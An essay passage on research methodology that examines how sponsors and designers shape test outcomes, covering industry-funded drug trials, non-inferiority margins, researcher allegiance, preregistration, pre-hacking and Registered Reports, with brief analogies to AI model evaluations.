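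A researcher who wants a certain result may also be able to guess which design will deliver it. Landy and colleagues showed the materials to 141 scientists and asked them to predict the results. The average forecasts correlated at 0.71 with the effects in the first sample. Most of this accuracy came from knowing which hypotheses were likely to be true, but the forecasters could also tell, less accurately, which designs for the same hypothesis would give larger effects.

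The conclusions stayed much the same after dropping the 18 designs that independent scientists had rated least informative, so bad designs probably don't explain the variation. The problem is probably larger than the experiment showed, because every design had to be a short online questionnaire and the organisers recruited the teams through their own professional networks. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, compared 45 designs for a single hypothesis and again found much more variation than chance would produce.

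Most of these designers had little to gain from any particular answer, so their experiments show how much a designer's choices can change the result. Other evidence is needed to tell whether people with a stake in the answer make choices that favor the one they want.

### Trials that companies pay for

Medicine has the most data on this, because companies fund many of the trials of their own products and journals usually print who paid. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 in every 100 industry-funded ones would. Six of the papers compared studies' conclusions with their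 results, and the conclusions of industry-funded studies were 0.83 times as likely as those of others to agree with the results.

Lundh and colleagues could not explain the difference with the standard checklist for bias, which covers features such as randomisation and blinding. A company can randomise and blind a trial perfectly after choosing a question likely to favour its drug. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reported that the reviewers also listed analysis, selective reporting and "spin" among the ways a sponsor might influence a study. A single risk ratio combines the effects of all of these with any real advantage that companies' drugs have.

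In *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015) searched a random half of the trials published in 2011 and found 319 that compared active treatments and had at least 100 participants. Companies funded 182 of these, and 82% of the company-funded trials favoured the newer treatment, compared with 63% of the rest. Rival companies could in principle limit each other's bias by running a trial together, but only three trials had two sponsors whose drugs competed.

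The result depended heavily on the type of trial. Of 57 company-funded trials designed to show that a treatment was non-inferior or equivalent to another, 55 succeeded, compared with 20 of 28 such trials without company funding. Trials in which companies set out to show that their treatment was better succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

### How a margin can secure a pass

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers try to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. A slightly less effective drug may still be worth using if it is safer or cheaper. Someone has to choose the non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse the new treatment can be and still pass.

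Suppose researchers test a new drug on 400 people and the standard drug on another 400, with a margin of 10 percentage points. If 68% recover on the new drug and 70% on the standard one, the estimated difference is −2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +4. The new drug passes because the whole interval lies above −10.

The table shows how often two drugs would pass such a trial. One is as good as the standard drug, and the other cures only 65% of patients. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for telling the two drugs apart.

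| Margin | Equally good drug passes | Drug that cures 65% passes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 34% | 2.5% | 13.5 |
| 10 points | 87% | 33% | 2.7 |
| 15 points | 99.6% | 86% | 1.2 |

With a 15-point margin, passing the test provides almost no evidence that the new drug is as good as the old one. Nobody has faked anything, and the formal conclusion, that the drug is less than 15 points worse, is true. That conclusion becomes misleading when an advertiser or a busy doctor shortens it to "as effective as".

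A wide margin also lets the company run a smaller trial. To give an equally good drug a 90% chance of passing, it would need around 1,800 patients per group with a 5-point margin, but only about 200 with a 15-point one. Enrolling more patients can make the test easier for a worse drug to pass. At a 10-point margin, the drug that cures 65% passes a third of the time with 400 patients per group, and more than 99% of the time with 4,000, because the larger trial measures the 5-point difference precisely enough to show that it is within the margin. A reader told only that the drug passed therefore learns less from the larger trial, even though its estimate of the difference is more precise.

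The choice of comparator can affect the result as much as the choice of margin. A new drug that cures 60% of patients would pass only 2.5% of the time against the 70% drug, with a 10-point margin and 400 patients per group. It would pass 82% of the time if the company instead compared it with an older drug, or a low dose of the better one, that also cures 60%. If doctors then adopted the new drug as the standard treatment, the next drug could be a few points worse and still pass.

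Careless work also makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass, whereas it makes an ordinary trial harder to pass. Suppose 30% of patients in each group stop taking their pills, and 40% of those recover anyway. The real gap of 10 points between the 70% and 60% drugs shrinks to 7, and the worse drug's chance of passing rises from 2.5% to about 14%. Weak elicitation likewise makes it easier for an AI model to pass a rule-out evaluation. Regulators can guard against wide margins by agreeing on them with companies beforehand, but the difficulty of the test also depends on how carefully it is run.

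Flacco and colleagues did not measure how wide the margins were in the 57 trials, so the 55 successes don't prove that companies set generous margins. They gave four possible explanations for the high success rate. Companies may run better trials, test drugs that early research has already shown promising, choose favourable designs, or leave failures unpublished. The company-funded trials were in fact larger and more often registered than the others. Flacco and colleagues said nobody could yet tell how much each explanation contributed.

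### Whether sponsors just back better drugs

One way to separate these explanations is to compare trials of the same drugs that had different funders. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, did this with 509 published randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, Wyeth sold the antidepressant Effexor, and Eli Lilly sold Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

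Across all the drug pairs, a drug looked 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its own manufacturer was involved. That is about half the average advantage of a drug over the weakest treatment in its trial, which was 0.35 standard deviations. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to come out as the best treatment in its trial, while the average chance of doing so was 39%.

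Oostrom found that companies tested more effective drugs than governments and universities did, as the sceptics suspected, and that they also chose weaker competitors. A simple comparison of company-funded and independent trials therefore mixes the influence of money with the quality of the drug and the choice of competitor. The 0.17 is what remains when the drug and the competitor are the same.

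Timing could still matter, because companies tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life, when results may be unusually good. When Oostrom kept only trials published after the drug's approval, the effect fell by 15%. The effect was larger when companies funded both sets of trials than when Oostrom compared company-funded trials with independent ones. This is consistent with sponsorship causing the effect, because two rival sponsors would push the result in opposite directions.

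Most of the effect seems to come from what happens after the trial. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials, and adding them reduced the effect by 20%. Many more must exist, because only 23% of the 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 had results in the data. If three trials were missing for every one available, and they resembled the 77 unpublished ones, including them would remove about 90% of the effect.

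Differences in dose, length, size and the kinds of patients enrolled explained only about 4%. Design could matter much more than that, because the confidence interval runs from −38% to 45% and Oostrom had no data on many features of the trials, such as how closely staff monitored patients. More importantly, the method deliberately removes the effect of choosing the comparator, which is probably the most powerful design choice a sponsor makes, and Oostrom found evidence that companies pick weaker competitors. The 0.17 is therefore a good estimate of how much sponsorship changes the reported result of a given comparison, but it leaves out whatever a company gains by choosing which comparison to run.

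These trials go back to the 1970s, and the effect was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require registration. Newer evidence is mixed. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding (92%) and 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). But the most cited trials are a poor guide to the success rate of all trials, because researchers and doctors have more reason to cite a trial when the treatment works.

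*Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found practically no link between industry involvement and the size of the effect in cardiovascular trials. The ratio between the two groups was 1.01, where 1 means no difference. However, only 12% of the trials had no industry funding, which was too few for a reliable comparison. As companies fund a growing share of trials in a field, it gets harder to measure how that funding affects the results.

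### Researchers who believe in their own therapy

Researchers can also have a non-financial stake in a result. Psychotherapy trials often involve people who invented, teach or practise one of the treatments, and psychologists call their attachment to that treatment researcher allegiance. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) repeat an early, much-quoted estimate from 1999 that allegiance explained 69% of the variation in the results of trials comparing therapies.

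That estimate now looks far too high. Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, disagreed about whether the link was large, small or absent. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013) therefore pooled 30 meta-analyses in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* and found a moderate and fairly robust association, according to the Society of Clinical Psychology's *The Problem of Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Research*. A moderate correlation is usually taken to be about 0.3, which would correspond to roughly 9% of the variation.

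Causation could run the other way. A therapist who sees one treatment work better in early trials has good reason to prefer it, and if it is better, later trials will also favor it. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments*, call this the true efficacy hypothesis. This is the same objection as the one about sponsors backing better drugs. Pooling more studies can't resolve it, because even 30 meta-analyses of a correlation don't establish its cause. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* likewise warns against treating a possible confounding factor as a proven cause.

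*Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* looked at how allegiance might bias trials, using 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. The researchers examined how evenly matched the two treatments were, how many patients each therapist had, and whether the trial was properly randomised. They favoured the view that allegiance biases results through weaknesses in these parts of a trial's design. For example, a therapist devoted to one treatment could deliver it in full but give a weaker version of its rival, perhaps without noticing, much as a drug trial could be biased by giving the rival drug at too low a dose.

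The causal case is weaker here than for drug sponsorship, where Oostrom could compare the same treatments under different funders. The blog post *allegiance effects* (2016) also points out that, in the 2013 analysis, meta-analysts who believed in allegiance bias were more likely to find it. Their beliefs may have influenced how they rated other people's allegiance, which would make the pooled figure somewhat too high. But that influence would itself be an allegiance effect, in researchers who were looking for one.

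## Preregistration: fixing the criteria before the results

Medical researchers were the first to preregister their studies, putting a dated plan on record before they saw the results. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, writes that clinical trial registries began in the 1960s to help doctors recruit patients, and that people realized only later that a public list would also make it harder to hide disappointing trials. Psychologists took up the idea during the replication crisis. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) reports that OSF, the Center for Open Science's online repository, held 38 preregistrations in 2012 and 36,675 by the end of 2019.

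### What a preregistration records

The more detailed of the two OSF forms that Bakker and colleagues studied has 26 questions. The researcher first states the research questions and hypotheses, then gives a sampling plan with the number of participants, the reason for that number, and the point at which data collection will stop. Next, the researcher lists what the study will manipulate and measure, and how to combine the measurements into scores. In the last main part, the researcher specifies the statistical model, the result that will count as support, which data to exclude, and how to handle missing answers. The repository stamps the finished form with the date and keeps a fixed copy. After collecting the data, the researcher runs the planned analyses, reports all of them, and links to the plan so that readers can compare it with the paper.

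Of the five things a test's author controls, preregistration fixes only when the criteria are set. The author still words the claim, picks the measure and sets the passing threshold, and can choose badly each time. A drug company could preregister the 15-point margin from the previous section's example, and the drug that cures fewer patients would still pass 86% of the time. Preregistration can also expose an author who switches measures or explains away a failure, but only if the plan was specific and somebody checks the paper against it.

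From 2015 to 2018, the Center for Open Science offered 1,000 prizes of $1,000 to researchers who filled in the detailed form and published the study. Its reviewers checked whether researchers had answered the form's questions, but did not judge the quality of the study. Bakker and colleagues later compared 52 plans written on this form with 53 written on a looser one. They scored how far each plan restricted 29 researcher degrees of freedom, which are choices that a researcher could reasonably make in more than one way. A choice left open scored 0, and one that the plan settled completely, with an explicit promise not to deviate, scored 3. The median plan averaged 0.81 on the detailed form and 0.57 on the looser one, and the highest average for any plan was 1.47.

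The scoring scale was strict in expecting researchers to promise that they would do nothing else, which few people think to do. But a score of 2 required only a description precise enough for someone else to follow, and most choices fell well short of that. A researcher who writes "we will use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale" can still decide later which items to count and how to handle skipped questions. Pairs of coders agreed only 14% of the time on how many hypotheses a plan contained, which suggests that many plans would be hard to enforce.

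### The error it is meant to prevent

Preregistration addresses the problem in the earlier example, where a researcher makes twenty comparisons and reports only the one that succeeded. Even ten independent tries at a false claim, each with a 5% false-positive rate, give about a 40% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). If a true claim would pass a single try 80% of the time, a pass on the only try has a likelihood ratio of 16, as in the earlier drug-trial example. With ten tries, a true claim is almost certain to pass at least once, so the ratio drops to about 1 ÷ 0.40, or 2.5. A reader who sees only the successful try will use 16 when the correct ratio is about 2.5. If the researcher commits to one test in a preregistered plan, the reader can know which ratio applies.

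Ordinary decisions about how to handle data can give researchers extra tries at a significant result, though few think of themselves as trying ten times. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated experiments with no real effect and 20 observations in each of two conditions. They counted how often at least one reasonable analysis came out significant at the 5% level, using 15,000 simulations for each row below.

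| What the researcher decides after seeing the data | False positives |
|---|---|
| Which of two related measures to use, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per condition | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| The first two of these | 14.4% |
| The first three | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

With all four choices open, a researcher studying a non-existent effect is more likely than not to find evidence for it. A stricter significance threshold of 1% reduces that chance only to 21.5%. Checking the results during data collection also produces more false positives than many researchers believed. Someone who starts with 10 observations per condition, tests after each additional one and stops at 50 will find a false effect 22% of the time.

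Simmons and colleagues then used such choices in a real experiment. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and asked for their dates of birth. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.04). Everything in the write-up was true, but it left out the choices that had produced the result. As a remedy, they proposed that authors decide before they start when to stop collecting data, and that they list every measure and condition. They admitted that this would not stop a determined cheat. A public, dated plan goes further because readers can check what was planned instead of taking the author's word for it.

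### Whether preregistered studies find less

If researchers have been producing false positives in this way, preregistered studies should succeed less often. The most striking evidence for this comes from heart trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Each trial cost over $500,000 a year, and researchers nearly always publish trials that large, so unpublished failures probably don't distort the results much. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All 25 later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public database, before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

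In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If they had been free to call that measure the main outcome, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) would have counted as successes, depending on whether the 12 include either of the two that succeeded anyway. That is about the same rate as before 2000.

Every registered trial was also recent, so something other than registration could explain the results. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some alternatives. Researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods, so the later drugs were not being tested against stronger treatments. Companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favorable results more likely. But approvals of new heart drugs had been declining since about 1998, so good new drugs may have become scarcer.

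A bigger problem is that Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it entered the database before publication, which could be years after the first patient enrolled. In their list, 18 of the 25 trials were first funded before 2000, the year the database opened. They credit the duty to declare outcomes in advance for the fall from 57% to 8%, but Maziarz notes that ClinicalTrials.gov at first collected no information about the main outcome. The fall is real, and choosing outcomes after the fact could well have inflated the early figure, but it is much less clear that registration stopped this practice.

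*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) made a better comparison by pairing each of 193 preregistered psychology studies with an unregistered one from the same year that cited much the same literature. The team expected fewer positive results in the preregistered studies but found 69%, against 68% in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller on average in the preregistered studies (a correlation of 0.29 against 0.36), but the difference could easily have been chance. The clearest benefit was in sample size, with a median of 216 participants in the preregistered studies and 116 in the unregistered ones. Researchers had also calculated in advance how many participants they needed in more than twice as many of the preregistered studies.

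This is weaker evidence against preregistration than it looks. For preregistered studies, van den Akker and colleagues counted the result for each hypothesis in the plan. For the other studies, which had no plan, they counted nearly every result in the results section, including minor ones the original researchers may not have cared about. That probably lowered the share of positive results among the unregistered studies. Researchers who counted only papers' main hypotheses have put the usual share between 79% and 96%. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 99% confidence interval that allows a true share for preregistered studies of about 55% to 79%. People who choose to preregister may also have been more careful to begin with. Earlier comparisons did find fewer positive results among preregistered studies, but they included Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews and accepts the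 plan before anyone collects data.

In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) looked for p-hacking in 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one is significant, and it tends to leave a surplus of results just past the significance threshold. Among trials published from 2018 to 2021, they found no meaningful difference between preregistered studies and the rest. However, preregistered studies with a complete pre-analysis plan had significantly less p-hacking. Many registrations had no such plan, or one too vague to constrain the analysis. Economists who write thorough plans may be more scrupulous anyway, so the plans may not explain the whole difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if registering a study reduces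 p-hacking only when the registration includes a thorough plan.

### How closely researchers follow their plans

A detailed plan helps only if the researcher follows it or says where they didn't. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared 300 published studies with their plans. Many plans lacked important details, and researchers often departed from them without saying so. The most common undisclosed departures concerned data collection, the statistical model and who was excluded. Longer templates produced better plans, but the plans did not improve over the years covered. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues) summarized this work and the comparison of 193 pairs, and concluded that preregistration did not appear to prevent p-hacking. Given the problems with the 193-pair comparison,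 it would be safer to say that preregistration has not been shown to prevent p-hacking.

Deviations from preregistered plans are common in other fields too. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (Rubin, 2025) collects estimates of how many preregistered studies deviate at least once. The estimates are 59% to 93% in psychology, 65% in gambling research, 84% in neuroscience and 87% in trials of exercise for cancer patients. The neuroscience figure comes from research using EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reported that 15 of 92 published studies had fully kept to their plans, in a sample that included some Registered Reports. The project's leader, Peter Clayson, attributed this to hurried reporting, not fraud, and said that nobody really knows how much the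 changes affect results. The project's search had found 385 registrations, about three-quarters of which had not yet led to a published paper.

The worst figures are for meta-analyses, which should be the easiest studies to plan because the data already exist. Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues (2025), in *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses*, found 1,403 meta-analyses published in psychology journals in 2021, of which 382 had a usable preregistration. They drew 100 of the 382 at random and checked 23 decisions in each. All 100 deviated from the plan, with a median of nine deviations and a median of eight undisclosed deviations.

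Many of these deviations were omissions from the plan, since Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues also counted a deviation when a paper described a step that the plan had left out. For example, only 37% of plans specified how the authors would look for publication bias. An omission still leaves authors just as free to choose a method after seeing the results as departing from the plan does. In 35 cases, the authors also updated their registered plan after finishing the study or submitting it to a journal, so a reader who opened the latest version would have seen a plan written after the results were known. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues did not test whether any of this changed a conclusion.

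Some deviations are harmless. When van den Akker and colleagues compared their 193 pairs, they realised that they should leave out predictions of no effect, which they had planned to include. They disclosed the change and reported the results with and without those predictions, which barely differed.

A more embarrassing case involved some of preregistration's best-known advocates. In 2023 Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had made new findings using preregistration, large samples and open methods, and had then tried to replicate their own and one another's. About 86% of the replications succeeded, which Protzko and colleagues attributed to these rigorous practices. They also stated that their analyses were preregistered. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer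 checked the plans and found that the analysis behind the headline claim had not been preregistered, although the individual experiments had. The project was originally meant to study whether effects shrink as researchers repeat an experiment.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors cited the false statement about preregistration, the misdescription of what the project was designed to test, measures and analyses chosen by people who already knew the data, and incomplete reporting. The authors accepted the retraction because of the false statement but disputed the other criticisms. The retraction removes what had looked like the best evidence that rigorous practices improve replication, though it doesn't show that they fail to do so. Even that evidence had no comparison group of laboratories working in the usual way. Preregistration was still useful here, because critics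 could catch the false statement only by checking the dated plans.

### Whether a plan lets others judge the test

The psychologist Daniel Lakens, one of preregistration's main defenders, claims that it lets other people see how severe a test was, not that it makes the test severe. For this, the plan must be complete, and the researcher must be able to show that they wrote it without access to the data. Mayo agrees, and argues in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* that defining a good test isn't enough, because scientists also need institutions that make it possible to audit one. She thinks some tests, such as the DNA match, don't need preregistration, but she sees a tension in calling for it while using statistical methods in which the number of tries doesn't affect the evidence.

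Rubin grants that a fixed, detailed plan can help people judge severity in Mayo's sense, but denies that it helps with severity in Popper's, although Lakens and others appeal to Popper. Popper proposed measuring severity by how much more probable the hypothesis makes the evidence:

severity = P(evidence | hypothesis and background knowledge) ÷ P(evidence | background knowledge)

If a theory gives a 90% chance to a result that scientists would otherwise have thought 10% likely, the severity is 9. The formula doesn't include the number of analyses the researcher tried or the date they thought of the hypothesis, so a preregistration can't help anyone calculate the severity. Popper also wanted the prediction to be surprising and to conflict with an accepted rival theory, and other scientists can judge both from the published paper. He expected researchers to be biased towards their own theories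 and relied on their colleagues to attack those theories.

Rubin reasons similarly about error rates. Suppose a researcher tests ten different hypotheses and reports only the one that passed. The chance that this particular test would pass by luck was still 5%. The 40% figure is the chance that at least one of the ten would pass by luck, and the researcher has made no claim about the whole set. That seems right when the hypotheses are really separate, but it doesn't work when the ten tests are ten attempts at one claim, such as ten ways of measuring whether a therapy helps. A reader who hears that the therapy helps needs to know how likely it was that *any* of the ten would have led to that announcement. Rubin would say that a claim resting on ten measures needs an error rate for all ten, and that a reader can tell this from the way the author states the claim. But if the author mentions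 only the successful measure, the reader needs a preregistered plan to find out about the other nine.

Rubin's second argument accepts Mayo's definition. Advocates tell researchers to treat a preregistration as "a plan, not a prison", and to depart from it when something unforeseen makes the planned analysis unsuitable. For example, a plan might specify Student's t-test, which assumes that two groups are equally variable. If the data suggest they aren't, a sensible researcher switches to Welch's t-test, which doesn't need that assumption. Mayo's severity depends on how a procedure would perform over many repetitions, and other samples would raise different problems and require different changes. Rubin argues that because nobody knows how many changes there would be, nobody can calculate the error rate, and readers are no better off than without a plan. This would apply even to a study that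 followed its plan exactly, if the researcher had been willing to change it.

This goes too far, because the formula behind the 40% figure assumes that the researcher runs all the tests and accepts any pass. A researcher who checks how variable the groups are, and then runs only the test suited to that variability, has one chance to pass. If each test has a 5% error rate in the samples where the researcher would use it, the whole procedure has a 5% error rate, however many other tests were available. The rate rises when the results influence the researcher's decision to switch tests. Lakens suggests that readers judge a deviation by asking which other analyses would have been defensible and whether they give the same answer. Readers can do that only if they have the original plan and know that there was a deviation. Because a typical meta-analysis has eight undisclosed deviations, Rubin's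 pessimism fits current practice better than it fits preregistration as Lakens defines it.

Rubin sees a use for preregistration where testers know their procedure so well that they never expect to depart from it, as in factory quality control. In research, though, he worries that announcing a plan makes people reluctant to abandon it when they should, and that a lucky guess gets the credit a good theory deserves.

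Szollosi and colleagues (2020) think the real problem is the theories. As Maziarz summarises their view, a result is credible if a theory explains the phenomenon well, and using statistical tests correctly can't make up for a theory that doesn't. If a theory predicts only that music affects how people feel, almost any result will fit it, and registering the prediction in advance does not make it riskier. The Beatles experiment supports this up to a point. Readers can reject that result without seeing a plan, because no serious theory allows a song to change a person's date of birth. But most false findings are more plausible, which is how they got published, and better theories would take years to develop. In the meantime, readers need to know how many analyses the author tried.

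### Pre-hacking

The evidence so far mostly concerns plans that were vague or that researchers ignored. Maziarz argues that the replication crisis would continue even if all plans were complete and researchers followed them. The argument has two premises. Journals reward results that differ from those already published, and reasonable changes to a design or analysis can weaken or reverse a result. Researchers in a crowded field therefore have a reason to look for a design that will produce something new, and they can often find one. They then preregister it, which Maziarz calls pre-hacking. Researchers would describe their methods honestly, but the literature would still fill up with careful studies that contradict each other.

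Researchers often know enough to plan a test that is likely to favor their hypothesis. Least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, gives extreme cases more weight than some alternatives do. Someone who suspects that a few patients respond very strongly to a treatment can plan to use least squares and expect a larger average effect. A company testing an older allergy drug that dries the mouth can plan to compare it with a sugar pill, when the drug might look less impressive against a placebo that also dried the mouth. The forecasters in Landy and colleagues' study also had some success predicting which designs would give larger effects.

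Preregistration protects against part of this problem. Suppose a researcher privately pilots ten designs for a false claim, and one of them works by luck. If the researcher preregisters that design and collects new data, its chance of passing goes back to 5%. Suppose instead that the design worked because its wording shifts answers by 0.3 standard deviations, whether or not the claim is true. With 200 people in each group, it will pass about 85% of the time, both in the pilot and in the preregistered study. The severity is then 0.15, and the likelihood ratio of a pass is at most 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.2. Preregistering this design and following the plan exactly would not make a pass stronger evidence for the claim.

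It can be hard to tell when such a choice is improper. An early trial of the breast-cancer drug trastuzumab admitted only patients whose tumours had a particular biomarker, and found a large benefit. A later trial in patients who did not meet the usual biomarker criteria found no significant benefit. Choosing the patients most likely to respond was good medicine, and would mislead only readers who applied the first result to breast cancer in general. Maziarz concedes that pre-hacking doesn't count as p-hacking under a strict definition, which requires someone to misuse statistics.

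Maziarz does not estimate how common pre-hacking is, and it would be difficult to find out, because a plan chosen for its likely result can look exactly like one chosen for good reasons. Maziarz also treats two situations as one, though they differ a lot for the reader. When many teams preregister different designs, their results will conflict, but a reader who sees all of them at least learns that the finding is fragile. The reader can't learn this if the person making a claim designs the only test of it, because there is no other result to compare.

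Maziarz mentions multiverse analysis as one remedy, in which researchers run every reasonable analysis of a dataset and report the full range of results. This takes the choice of analysis away from the author, but all the results still come from one experiment. Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) pooled 19 social science projects and found that differences in design changed results about as much as differences in analysis. To cover the design as well, researchers would have to run many versions of the experiment, as Landy and colleagues did with about 15,000 people. Having someone other than the author criticise the one design before the study begins is much cheaper.

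## Outside review of a test before it is run

In 1975 the parapsychologist Martin Johnson proposed that researchers write most of a paper before doing the experiment. They would describe the problem, the hypothesis and the method, leave the tables empty, and run the experiment only once an editor had promised to publish the paper whatever the result. Parapsychologists studied claims such as telepathy, and outsiders had good reason to suspect that failures went unreported. A similar idea reached mainstream psychology and neuroscience in 2013, when the journal *Cortex* introduced the Registered Report.

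### From plan to publication

A Registered Report goes through review twice, once before the author collects any data and once after. For the first review, the author submits the hypotheses, methods and planned analyses. *Registered Report 2.0* describes the procedure at Peer Community In Registered Reports, a platform where researchers review each other's plans and papers. An editor and the platform's board turn away unsuitable plans. Reviewers examine the rest in depth and can press the author to reword a hypothesis, replace a measure, recruit more participants or set a stricter threshold.

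If the revised plan is good enough, the platform accepts the paper in principle. It must then recommend the finished article whatever the result, provided the author follows the plan and interprets the results in line with the evidence. The platform also puts a dated copy of the plan on OSF, which can stay private for a while.

After the study, the author adds the results and conclusions, and reviewers compare the paper with the plan. Under the *Registered Reports Guidelines*, which any journal may adapt, editors disregard how important, novel or clear the results seem. The author can add unplanned analyses but has to report them separately.

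A journal can still reject the paper if a quality check shows that the study could not have answered the question. Suppose a researcher claims that anxiety has no effect on memory, and tries to make half the participants anxious. If the procedure doesn't frighten anyone, the two groups will remember equally well and the claim will pass the test. Reviewers can guard against this by requiring evidence that the procedure made those participants anxious. Careless work could help a drug pass a non-inferiority trial in the same way, so these checks matter most when the author hopes to find no difference.

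Preregistration alone only ensures that the author makes choices before running the test. A Registered Report also lets other people veto the wording of the claim, the measure and the pass line, and it makes a failure harder to hide or explain away. But the author still picks the question and drafts the test. Reviewers mostly respond to the design they are given, and may never think of a harder test the author left out.

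Guaranteed publication also reduces, but doesn't eliminate, what an author gains from a pass. In a doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) found that papers with more supported hypotheses tended to receive more citations, in both Registered Reports and ordinary papers.

### How often the author's hypothesis survives

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

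O'Mahony later matched each of 170 Registered Reports, from psychology, health and related fields, with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period. This dealt with a weakness in the earlier comparison, which took most of its ordinary papers from other journals that may have had generally laxer standards. O'Mahony also counted every hypothesis instead of only the first.

| Hypotheses counted | Registered Reports | Ordinary papers |
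|---|---|---|
| First in each paper (Scheel and colleagues) | 44% | 96% |
| First in each paper, without replications (Scheel and colleagues) | 50% | 95–96% |
| All, with full or partial support (O'Mahony, average per paper) | 46% | 78% |
| All, with full support only (O'Mahony, average per paper) | 35% | 62% |

The gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 32 in the closer comparison, almost entirely because the success rate for ordinary papers is lower. Scheel and colleagues had suspected that ordinary papers might list their successful hypotheses first, which would make the 96% too high for all hypotheses. The two studies also differed in their journals and scoring, so the order of the hypotheses may not explain the whole change.

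Replications explain little of the gap. Psychologists often use Registered Reports to repeat earlier studies, and many of these replications fail, but excluding them raised the success rate only from 44% to 50%.

Authors may also send different hypotheses to the two kinds of review, which is harder to rule out. A researcher who doubts a hypothesis has more to gain from a Registered Report, because an ordinary journal might reject the paper if the hypothesis failed. Choosing the more demanding route may therefore be a sign of doubt when publication is guaranteed, even though an AI developer's choice of a demanding test could be a sign of confidence.

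Even if ordinary papers tested only true hypotheses, the 96% success rate would still be a sign of selection. Suppose each study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which is a common target. Out of 100 studies, 80 would succeed and 20 would fail. For successes to make up 96% of the published results, about 17 of the 20 failures would have to go unpublished, or researchers would have to turn 16 of them into successes through flexible analysis or by listing first a hypothesis that happened to succeed.

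But selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap either. If Registered Reports have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding a false one, a success rate of 44% implies that about 46% of their hypotheses are true. If ordinary researchers tested the same mix of hypotheses with an 80% chance of detecting real effects, about 60 of every 100 studies would fail. About 59 of those 60 would have to disappear to leave a literature that is 96% positive. It seems more likely that ordinary researchers test safer hypotheses and that many of their failures go missing.

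The success rate of Registered Reports is also well below the 69% that van den Akker and colleagues found in studies preregistered without this kind of review. The samples differ too much for the gap to measure the effect of review, but one would expect such a gap if a plan restrains authors more when other people have approved it and a failure will still be published.

### Whether the studies are better

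A lower success rate doesn't by itself make a test more severe, because a badly run study with too few participants also fails to support many hypotheses, including true ones. To assess quality directly, Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) had 353 researchers review papers from a set of 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison papers in psychology and neuroscience. The Registered Reports did better on the study's 19 criteria, according to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor*. The Center promotes the format, and several of its staff worked on the study, so it has a stake in the result.

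O'Mahony found that Registered Reports were more likely than ordinary papers to share data and other materials, and more often used methods associated with rigour. In a much smaller comparison of 12 papers of each kind, O'Mahony looked for hypotheses that authors had invented after seeing the results, and found signs of this only in the ordinary papers.

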